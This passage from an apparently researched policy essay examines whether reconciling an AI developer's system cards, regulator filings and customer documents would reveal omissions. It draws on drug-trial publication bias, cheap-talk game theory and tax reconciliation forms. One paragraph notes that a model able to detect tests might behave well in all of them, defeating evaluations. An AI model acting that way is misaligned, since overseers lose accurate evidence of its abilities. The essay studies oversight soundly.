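| Whether the assumptions were valid | 2.3 and 3.0 | 1.9 and 2.0 |
| How severe the disagreements were | 1.0 and 1.5 | 2.5 and 3.0 |
| Whether the disagreements were valid | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.5 and 3.0 |

The viewpoint teams noticed less obvious things, and their disagreements mattered more. They also contributed most of the new requirements that 11 project members rated highest. Using viewpoints no longer took extra time, perhaps because these students had better software. The viewpoint teams reported 10 and 15.5 hours of work, and the other teams reported 13 and 20.

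This is the best support for the first premise, but it comes from only four student teams, with one expert rating two to four disagreements per team. It also complicates the third premise, because the viewpoint teams' assumptions were less often correct. One team, for instance, wrongly assumed that permission to deposit work on someone else's behalf needed no time limit. Khatwani and colleagues think such assumptions are worth stating even if they are imperfect. A developer therefore needs someone to check each apparent discovery before anyone acts on it.

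Separate viewpoints may also help only while people are still finding out what matters. In experiments with models ranging from correct to very incorrect, Menzies, Easterbrook and colleagues (1999) found that including several conflicting viewpoints made no significant difference to the models' expressive power. They thought viewpoints were still useful for gathering requirements, but that the result suggested limits to their benefits once modelling had begun.

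### Findings that get lost before anyone compares them

The NASA experiment took the second premise for granted by crediting each simulated team with every defect that any member noticed. Real teams have to agree on a list. Three of the experiments that Regnell and colleagues summarize tested meetings and found no net improvement, because the defects that individuals had found but the team then lost offset those that people discovered together.

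Merging can lose information too. In the Cincinnati study, eight elements from one viewpoint team's individual models and six from the other's were missing from the merged model. Six of the eight and five of the six were related to assumptions, disagreements or requirements that the teams had listed. A developer that combines several views into one document should therefore keep the originals and record what it dropped.

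### Two accounts of the same drug trials

Medicine provides much larger comparisons. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States submits its trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but for many years it could largely choose which results to publish in journals. So regulators and doctors had different accounts of the same trials.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared these accounts for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. Turner and colleagues used the FDA's reviews to determine whether each trial had succeeded on the main measure chosen for it in advance, then looked for a matching journal article.

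| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the result as positive instead | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%. The FDA's files showed positive results in 38 of 74 trials, or 51%. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published effect was about a third larger.

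The direction of these differences is good evidence for the third premise. Companies left only one positive trial unpublished, but 22 of the others. If articles had gone missing at random, the numbers of positive and negative trials missing would have been about equal. Anyone comparing AI documents could use the same test by counting how many differences make the model look better to the public than to the regulator, and how many make it look worse. A few in each direction might be carelessness, but 20 in one direction and none in the other would need an explanation.

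In a 2022 follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of them positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published as negative and two as positive, while six remained unpublished. The published trials overstated the drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for older antidepressants. Reporting became more honest after new rules on registering trials and disclosing results, but a comparison of older and newer drugs can't show that the rules were the cause.

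*Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies of Health Care Interventions* (Golder et al., 2016) reviewed 28 studies that had compared published and unpublished information on adverse events, such as side effects and deaths. Where both versions of a study were available, a median of 46% of the published documents had any information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones. Researchers who relied on the published versions would have missed a median of 64% of the events, with a range of 43% to 100%.

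The omissions affected estimates of risk less than these figures suggest. Golder and colleagues found 20 analyses that pooled results both with and without the unpublished data. Adding the data made 15 of the estimates more precise, but usually didn't markedly change the direction or statistical significance of the risk. A large omission can therefore leave the conclusion unchanged. A reader who finds that a system card leaves out half the failures reported in a regulator filing should ask to see them, but shouldn't assume that the model is more dangerous than the developer concluded.

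### What carries over to AI

Drug companies and frontier developers are most alike in their motives. Both have commercial reasons to tell customers about their successes and a legal duty to tell regulators more. The drug studies also show that people can find serious omissions without running new experiments if they have both accounts.

The comparison was unusually easy in medicine, though. Companies register drug trials with the FDA, so Turner and colleagues knew how many articles to look for. AI developers have no comparable register of evaluations. An outsider who finds ten favourable results in a system card can't tell whether the developer ran ten tests or 40. The evaluation methods viewpoint for Larch requires a list of every planned test, which would help only if somebody outside the company received it before the results came in.

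Each trial also had a protocol that stated the main measure of success in advance, so Turner and colleagues could tell when an article presented a different measure as the main result. AI evaluators often adjust their prompts, tools and scoring during a test, sometimes for good reasons. Without a dated protocol, a reader can't easily tell whether those changes improved the method or were made to get a better result.

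The journal article and the FDA's file also described the same pill. Documents about an AI model may describe different versions or filter settings, so more of the differences between the documents will have innocent explanations.

The FDA's files also differed from the articles because agency staff had reviewed the data and reached their own judgement. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer writes the Safety and Security Model Report, even though the AI Office reads it. A developer that misunderstood its results could repeat the mistake in both this report and its system card. The drug studies are therefore better evidence for independent review than for having one company write several documents.

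These studies are also evidence only about withheld information, since somebody at the drug companies knew about every unpublished trial. They can't show that comparing documents uncovers dangers nobody has recognized.

### When every view rests on the same mistake

Suppose testers ask Larch to break into a practice network, but a fault in the test software blocks half of its commands. Larch fails all 60 tasks. The developer reports "no significant ability" in the system card, gives the full results to the regulator and tells customers they need no special precautions. The documents are consistent and each answers its readers' questions, but all of them are wrong because they rely on the same faulty test.

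Agreement between documents is good evidence only if they could have disagreed. Let *c* be the chance that some shared flaw makes every test miss a dangerous ability. If there is no such flaw, let each test miss it independently with probability *m*. The chance that *n* tests all miss it is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ⁿ.

With *c* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.2, one test misses the ability 28% of the time, and three tests all miss it about 11% of the time. Adding more tests of the same kind can never bring the chance of missing it below 10%. Writing more documents about a single test leaves that chance at 28%.

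Medicine has the same limit. An eight-week antidepressant trial can't reveal a harm that appears after a year. The FDA's review and the journal article would both omit that harm, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

The Lund experiment shows that agreement between readers can be misleading. Fifteen students read the parking garage document from three perspectives, and all of them missed the same six of its 30 known defects. The researchers knew about these six only because they had a list of the defects, and nobody has such a list for a frontier model.

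Engineers sometimes use the overlap between reviewers to estimate how many defects remain. If two groups find *a* and *b* defects, with *k* in common, the simplest estimate of the total is *ab*/*k*. A large overlap suggests that they have found nearly everything. In the parking garage document, reviewers using one perspective found 19 defects and those using another found 18, with 13 in common, which gives an estimate of 26. The other two pairs of perspectives give 23 and 25. The true number was 30, of which reviewers using the three perspectives found 24 in total. All the estimates were too low because some defects were harder than others for everyone to find.

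Reviewers of AI documents could make the same mistake if they took agreement among a system card, a filing and a customer guide as a sign that little remained to be found. Evaluations are especially likely to share a flaw if the model can detect tests, since it might behave well in all of them.

Correspondences can at least make the dependence visible. The "supportedBy" relation described earlier links each safety claim to the test results behind it. A reader who follows those links from three documents to the same test should count it as one piece of evidence. Instead of describing that test in a fourth document, the developer could then work on a test that would fail for different reasons, such as one that uses different software, other testers or records of the model's real use.

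## Who can compare the documents, and how that affects candour

A reader needs access to all the documents to trace their claims back to the same test. Hardly anyone outside the developer has that access, and giving it to more people could change what the developer is willing to write.

### Who sees what

The table below shows who receives each kind of document under the EU and Californian rules described earlier.

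| Reader | System card and safety framework | EU documentation form | EU model report | California's summaries of internal-use risk | Internal reports and test records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Its own entries, on request | Yes | No | Only what it asks for and obtains |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
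| Deployers | Yes | Their own entries | Public summary, if there is one | No | Only what the developer shares |
| External reviewers | Yes | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |
| The public | Yes | Only what the developer publishes | Public summary, if there is one | No | No |

Only the developer can compare all the documents. The AI Office has the widest access of any outsider with a legal right to documents, because it can check the model report and the form against what the developer has published. California's Office of Emergency Services can check its confidential summaries against the public safety framework. Neither office automatically receives the other's confidential documents, and New York's new office will have the same problem from January.

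Suppose the developer of Larch tells the AI Office that staff review every alert about its internal AI agents, but tells California that they review one in ten. Each statement could seem reasonable on its own. Only the developer, or a reviewer it allowed to read both documents, could notice the conflict.

An external reviewer can therefore see more than a regulator does, as METR did when it read Anthropic's internal risk report, but only with the developer's permission. Deployers see fewer documents, but they see how the model behaves in their own products, so they could discover a false claim in the customer guide without comparing it with a second document.

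### Why developers keep some documents apart

A detailed account of how a developer trained its model could help competitors copy the model. Similarly, *Corporate Tax Disclosure* (Hoopes, Robinson and Slemrod, 2023), a review of research on what companies tell tax authorities and the public, notes that disclosure might show competitors which of a company's products are most profitable, or let them copy its tax planning. An AI developer also has to protect security details, such as where it stores a model's weights.

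These are good reasons to keep information from competitors, thieves and attackers. They don't rule out letting one trusted person read two confidential documents, although each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

Another reason is that people may report more frankly in confidence. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) give two examples in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*. Someone writing a letter of recommendation may be less honest if the candidate will read it, and heads of state who had to negotiate in public might do nothing but posture. Similarly, a developer might admit to a regulator that its monitoring would probably miss a certain kind of misbehaviour, but leave this out of a report for customers.

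Confidentiality can also hide inconsistency. Hoopes and colleagues observe that a company may want to give different stakeholders different, even contradictory, answers to the same question. They mention an allegation that a property company valued the same assets much higher for insurance than for property tax. A frontier developer might likewise want investors to think its model is extremely capable and regulators to think it is not capable enough to be dangerous.

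### When a second audience makes a speaker more honest

Farrell and Gibbons show that adding an audience can make a speaker either more or less honest, depending on what the speaker stands to gain. Their model concerns "cheap talk", meaning claims that require no sacrifice from the speaker, are not binding and cannot be verified.

Suppose a developer knows whether its new model's capability is high or low, but investors and regulators do not. Investors who believe it is high put in more money, while regulators who believe it is high impose stricter safeguards.

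The table gives the developer's score with each audience when that audience believes the truth. The baseline is a score of zero when the audience has a false belief, so a score of −1 means that the developer would prefer that audience to be wrong.

| True capability | Score with investors | Score with regulators | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Low | −1 | 3 | 2 |

In a private report to investors, if capability is high, the developer scores 3 by telling the truth and zero by lying, so it reports "high". If capability is low, it scores −1 by telling the truth and zero by lying, so it again reports "high". Investors hear "high" either way, so they learn nothing. For the same reason, regulators always hear "low" in private and learn nothing either.

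In a public report, the developer has to tell both audiences the same thing. If capability is high, the developer earns 3 − 1 = 2 by telling the truth and zero by lying. If it is low, the developer earns −1 + 3 = 2 by telling the truth and zero by lying. The developer therefore does best by telling the truth, so both audiences can believe the report. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline". It works because the developer is tempted to exaggerate capability to investors and understate it to regulators, but can't do both in one report.

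More generally, let *v* be the speaker's score with the first audience when that audience believes the truth, and let *w* be the corresponding score with the second. A private report to the first audience can be credible only if *v* is at least zero in both states, and a public report only if *v* + *w* is.

Reconciling the documents could have much the same effect as a public report, even if they stayed confidential. If somebody compares what investors and regulators have heard, the developer can no longer safely tell them different things.

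### When a second audience makes a speaker less honest

Suppose the developer finds a flaw, either serious or minor, in Larch's safeguards. A government security agency could help fix it, so the developer benefits if the agency knows how serious it is. But customers might leave if they learned that the flaw was serious.

| True state of the flaw | Score with the agency | Score with customers | Sum |
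|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In a private report to the agency, the developer gets 1 for telling the truth and 0 for lying, whether the flaw is serious or minor, so the agency can believe the report. If the report is public and the flaw is serious, the developer gets −2 for telling the truth and 0 for lying. The developer would therefore report "minor" whatever the truth was, and the agency would lose information that it could have had in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this "subversion".

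The result depends on the size of the loss. If the developer lost only 0.5 with customers over a serious flaw, the sums would be 0.5 and 2, and a public report would be credible. Publishing every safety report could therefore make developers more honest about moderately embarrassing problems but less honest about the worst ones.

A developer may also prefer to say nothing. In the first example, suppose that without a report, investors assume capability is high and regulators assume it is low. Whatever the truth is, one audience is right and the other is wrong, so the developer's payoff from silence is always 3, compared with only 2 from an honest public report. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that in such cases a speaker might refuse to make a public statement but still make private ones that would be meaningless.

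This is an argument for requiring a public report instead of waiting for the developer to volunteer one. More sceptical audiences could also solve the problem. If investors took silence to mean low capability and regulators took it to mean high, the developer would earn −1 by staying silent, whatever the truth was, and would do better to speak.

The model is deliberately simple, and some of its results don't hold in more complicated cases. For example, with two possible states, a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private would also be honest with both in public. But *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) found that with three types of speaker, credible communication may be possible in private but not in public. A frontier model has many abilities that can vary by degree, so these calculations show what can happen rather than what a particular developer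 will do.

Some experimental evidence supports the basic idea. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play such games in a laboratory. Speakers conveyed more information in games where honest communication is possible in theory, and adding a second audience changed what they told the first. But laboratory games lack the lawyers, reputations and large sums of money that influence a company's reports.

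### Penalties, evidence and leaks

One way a developer's documents differ from cheap talk is that lying to a regulator may be illegal. In the first example, a developer with a highly capable model gains 1 by misleading regulators in private. If it faced a penalty of 12 and a 10% chance of being caught, the expected penalty would be 1.2, so it would do better to tell the truth. If the chance were only 5%, the expected penalty would be 0.6, and it would still gain by lying. Comparing documents can therefore make existing penalties more effective by raising the chance of catching a false statement.

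Regulators can also check some claims. A developer can't easily understate its model's skill at biology if the regulator can repeat the test. Regulators will find it much harder to check how many tests the developer abandoned, what its staff expect from the next model, or why it thinks a risk is low. The cheap-talk model applies best to statements like these, and Anthropic's and METR's accounts of the same risk also diverged on them.

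Leaks make a private report partly public. Suppose the developer is deciding whether to tell the security agency the truth about a serious flaw, and customers will assume the flaw is minor unless the report leaks. If the probability of a leak is *p*, the developer's expected payoff is 1 − 3*p* from telling the truth and zero from lying, so it will tell the truth only if *p* is below one in three. An agency that wants candid reports therefore has to keep them secure, and it should be cautious about passing them to several other offices for comparison.

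### A compulsory reconciliation in US tax law

American companies have long had to explain to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) why the profit they report to shareholders differs from their taxable income. Accounting rules and tax law treat many items differently, so a gap between the two figures can be legitimate.

The two audiences can also give a company opposing incentives. During the inflation of the 1970s, many companies kept valuing their inventory in a way that raised both their reported profits and their tax bills. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that they wanted the stock market to think their profits were high. They add that this isn't cheap talk, because reporting a higher profit directly increased the tax.

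From 1964, companies explained the difference on a form called Schedule M-1. Large companies switched to the more detailed Schedule M-3 in December 2004. *Prelude to Schedule M-3*, by Boynton, DeFilippes and Legel, says the aim was to make the reconciliation more transparent and the data easier to interpret.

The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule M-3 (Form 1120)* generally require corporations with at least $10 million in assets to file the schedule. Those with at least $50 million must complete all of it, while smaller filers can replace the most detailed parts with an older form. The company starts with the profit in its worldwide accounts and removes businesses that are not part of its US tax return. It then lists each remaining difference in items such as depreciation, stock options and fines, labels it temporary or permanent, and arrives at its taxable income.

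For example, suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million. To get that figure, it subtracted $20 million for the ageing of its machines, but tax law lets it subtract $30 million this year and less later. This temporary difference lowers its taxable income by $10 million. It also subtracted a $5 million fine that tax law doesn't let it deduct, a permanent difference that adds $5 million. Its taxable income is therefore $95 million (100 − 10 + 5).

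Schedule M-3 is similar to the reconciliation table for Larch, which also classified and explained each difference. But the differences in Schedule M-3 have to add up to the gap between the two profit figures, so if the company left out the fine, the total would be wrong by $5 million. A system card and a regulator filing have no common total, so a missing row would be much harder to notice.

### What the tax reconciliation achieved

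The evidence on Schedule M-3 is mixed and mostly disappointing. According to Hoopes and colleagues, a 2011 study by Donohoe and McGill found that share prices moved as if investors expected the form to raise companies' taxes or compliance costs. The study also found that the form deterred some tax avoidance in the short term.

The effect doesn't seem to have lasted. *Increased Tax Disclosures and Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Henry, Massel and Towery, 2016) found that Schedule M-3 was associated with more tax avoidance in the long term, especially among companies that operated only in the United States. It is hard to see why a reconciliation would cause avoidance, and Hoopes and colleagues suggest that other influences may have affected the measurements. Still, the study gives no sign of a lasting deterrent.

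One possible reason is that the IRS didn't use the form enough. The professional body for American accountants complained that, outside one special programme, examiners still asked companies for complete details of every account. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it collected reconciliations but didn't use them to decide what to investigate.

*Tax Avoidance and Geographic Earnings Disclosure* (2012) reports a more encouraging result. After an accounting rule changed in 1998, some US multinationals stopped publishing their earnings by region, and these companies paid lower tax rates worldwide. The connection weakened after the IRS introduced Schedule M-3, a detailed reconciliation of a company's financial accounts with its taxable income. Perhaps companies gained less by hiding information from the public once the IRS had that reconciliation.

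A later form, Schedule UTP, had a clearer effect on candour. Companies keep reserves in their public accounts in case a tax authority rejects a deduction or other benefit they have claimed, which amounts to admitting that the claim is uncertain. From 2010, large companies that made this admission had to list and explain the uncertain tax positions behind their reserves in a confidential filing to the IRS.

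Towery's *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures of Tax Uncertainty* compares confidential tax returns with public accounts from 2007 to 2011. The disclosure requirement applied to companies with at least $100 million in assets two years before it applied to smaller ones, so Towery could compare the two groups as well as the periods before and after. Companies reported lower reserves after it took effect but claimed no fewer tax benefits. They seem to have made their public accounts less cautious to avoid telling the IRS more. Reserves fell further among companies under continual audit, which had the most reason to expect the IRS to follow up.

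According to Manlove (2025), in *The Effect of Increased Private Tax Disclosure on the Relevance of Reserves*, companies had previously overstated their reserves, so part of the fall may have been a correction. Hoopes and colleagues also describe research by Bozanic and others, who found that companies published more tax information in their annual reports after Schedule UTP began, perhaps because the IRS already had the details. Linking documents can therefore increase disclosure in one place and reduce it in another.

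AI regulators should choose carefully what triggers a duty to explain. If a developer had to send a confidential file on every risk it acknowledged in a system card, it could avoid work by acknowledging fewer risks. A requirement to account for every planned evaluation, whether or not the system card mentions it, would be harder to avoid. Schedule M-3 is similar in that a company must reconcile its two profit figures whatever it admits about them.

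### The auditors promised by the end of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports.

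The companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may arrive before there is an agreed standard to apply. The companies also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

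Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work, not whether a company's documents agree. But the two tasks overlap, because an auditor who found that a filter didn't cover some customers could easily check whether the system card and the customer guide mention the exception. Adding document comparison to the auditor's contract would probably cost much less than hiring someone else to do it.

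Auditors can compare the documents only if they have the right access. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish their findings. Krywko reports several objections in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors given a million documents can achieve no more than auditors given none. He thinks they mainly need access to people, which is certainly true of reconciliation, since an engineer may be the only person who knows why two test results differ.

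Auditors who work beside employees may become friends with them and then have to criticize their work. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Amodei would let Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged and security-sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards doubted that the company could keep commercial and political considerations out of those decisions. One safeguard would be to let the auditor state how many conflicts the redacted passages describe and how serious they are.

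Auditors also need enough expertise to judge the company's explanations. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. This would be expensive, but a team that only compared documents could be smaller and call on specialists when it found a conflict it couldn't explain.

### Checking documents with language models

Language models could reduce the work involved in the first search. A model could list the claims in each document, group those on the same subject and flag possible conflicts for a person to check. It should examine all the documents together instead of in pairs.

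Suppose a set of documents contains 1,000 pairs of statements on the same subjects, and ten of those pairs conflict. A checker that caught 90% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged 5% of the other pairs would flag nine real conflicts and about 50 false ones. A person would then read about 59 pairs instead of 1,000, but only about one in seven would be a real conflict, and the checker would have missed one conflict.

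These error rates are invented. Anthropic has used Claude for a related task, reviewing millions of transcripts for serious incidents, but that doesn't show how well a model can find conflicts between a system card and a confidential filing. Researchers could measure this by planting known contradictions in realistic documents, as the NASA experimenters planted defects, and counting how many the model and human reviewers each found. They should also plant harmless differences, such as rounded figures and results from different versions, to measure false alarms.

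If a developer used its own model to check its documents, the model might reproduce the developer's assumptions about what a term means or which exceptions are obvious. Sending confidential documents to a competitor's model would create a security problem. An auditor could instead run an open-weight model on a computer in the developer's offices, then ask staff about whatever it flagged.

### Choosing who compares the documents

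The developer can compare the documents most easily because it already has them, the test records and the people who wrote them. It could also correct mistakes before publication. However, it lacks independence, since the employee who finds a conflict may have to report it to the manager who caused it. Nobody outside the developer could check its explanations, either.

Regulators are more independent and can require answers, but each has only some of the documents. Tax authorities faced a similar problem because none could reliably see what a multinational reported in other countries. Large multinationals now file a confidential report listing their income, taxes and employees in each country, and tax authorities exchange these reports. Two studies that Hoopes and colleagues review found that companies' effective tax rates rose afterwards, though by less than one percentage point. A common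 AI report shared among regulators might have a similarly modest benefit but also create more opportunities for leaks.

In the United States, the government could do the work itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry. The framework it discusses would require the government's testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate models before release. But developers could release their models anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the review could become a formality if CAISI were understaffed.

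The government already has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the administration withheld a voluntary framework for frontier models from the public. Outsiders can't tell whether a company's documents match its commitments if those commitments are secret.

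External reviewers can compare documents written for different regulators without the regulators having to share them with each other. But a reviewer that depends on the company for access and payment has a reason to avoid criticising it. A regulator or the board's independent committee could choose the reviewer instead, and a contract could guarantee access for a fixed period regardless of early findings.

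It would probably be most practical for the developer to prepare the reconciliation and for an external reviewer to check it. The reviewer would check every claim that affects whether the model can be released, plus a random sample of the others, which the reviewer would draw. Regulators would receive the full table, while the public would learn how many differences of each kind remained unexplained. The requirement could apply only to the largest developers, much as Schedule M-3 exempts small companies. However, Hoopes and colleagues warn that companies often take steps to avoid disclosure rules that don't apply to everyone.

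Developers would also need a reason to be candid. In the IRS's Compliance Assurance Process, companies disclose more and accept real-time audits in exchange for certainty about their taxes. Many have volunteered, and the IRS has expanded the programme. An AI regulator could agree to review a reconciliation before a model's release and confirm how it interprets any disputed commitment. With such an arrangement, OpenAI and its critics might have settled the wording of its cybersecurity rule before GPT-5.3-Codex came out.

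The regulator could also reduce penalties for conflicts that a developer recorded and corrected promptly, while keeping full penalties for those it knowingly concealed. In Farrell and Gibbons's terms, this would raise the developer's score for telling the truth. But the regulator would have to keep the original wording on record, so that weakening a promise did not count as correcting a conflict.
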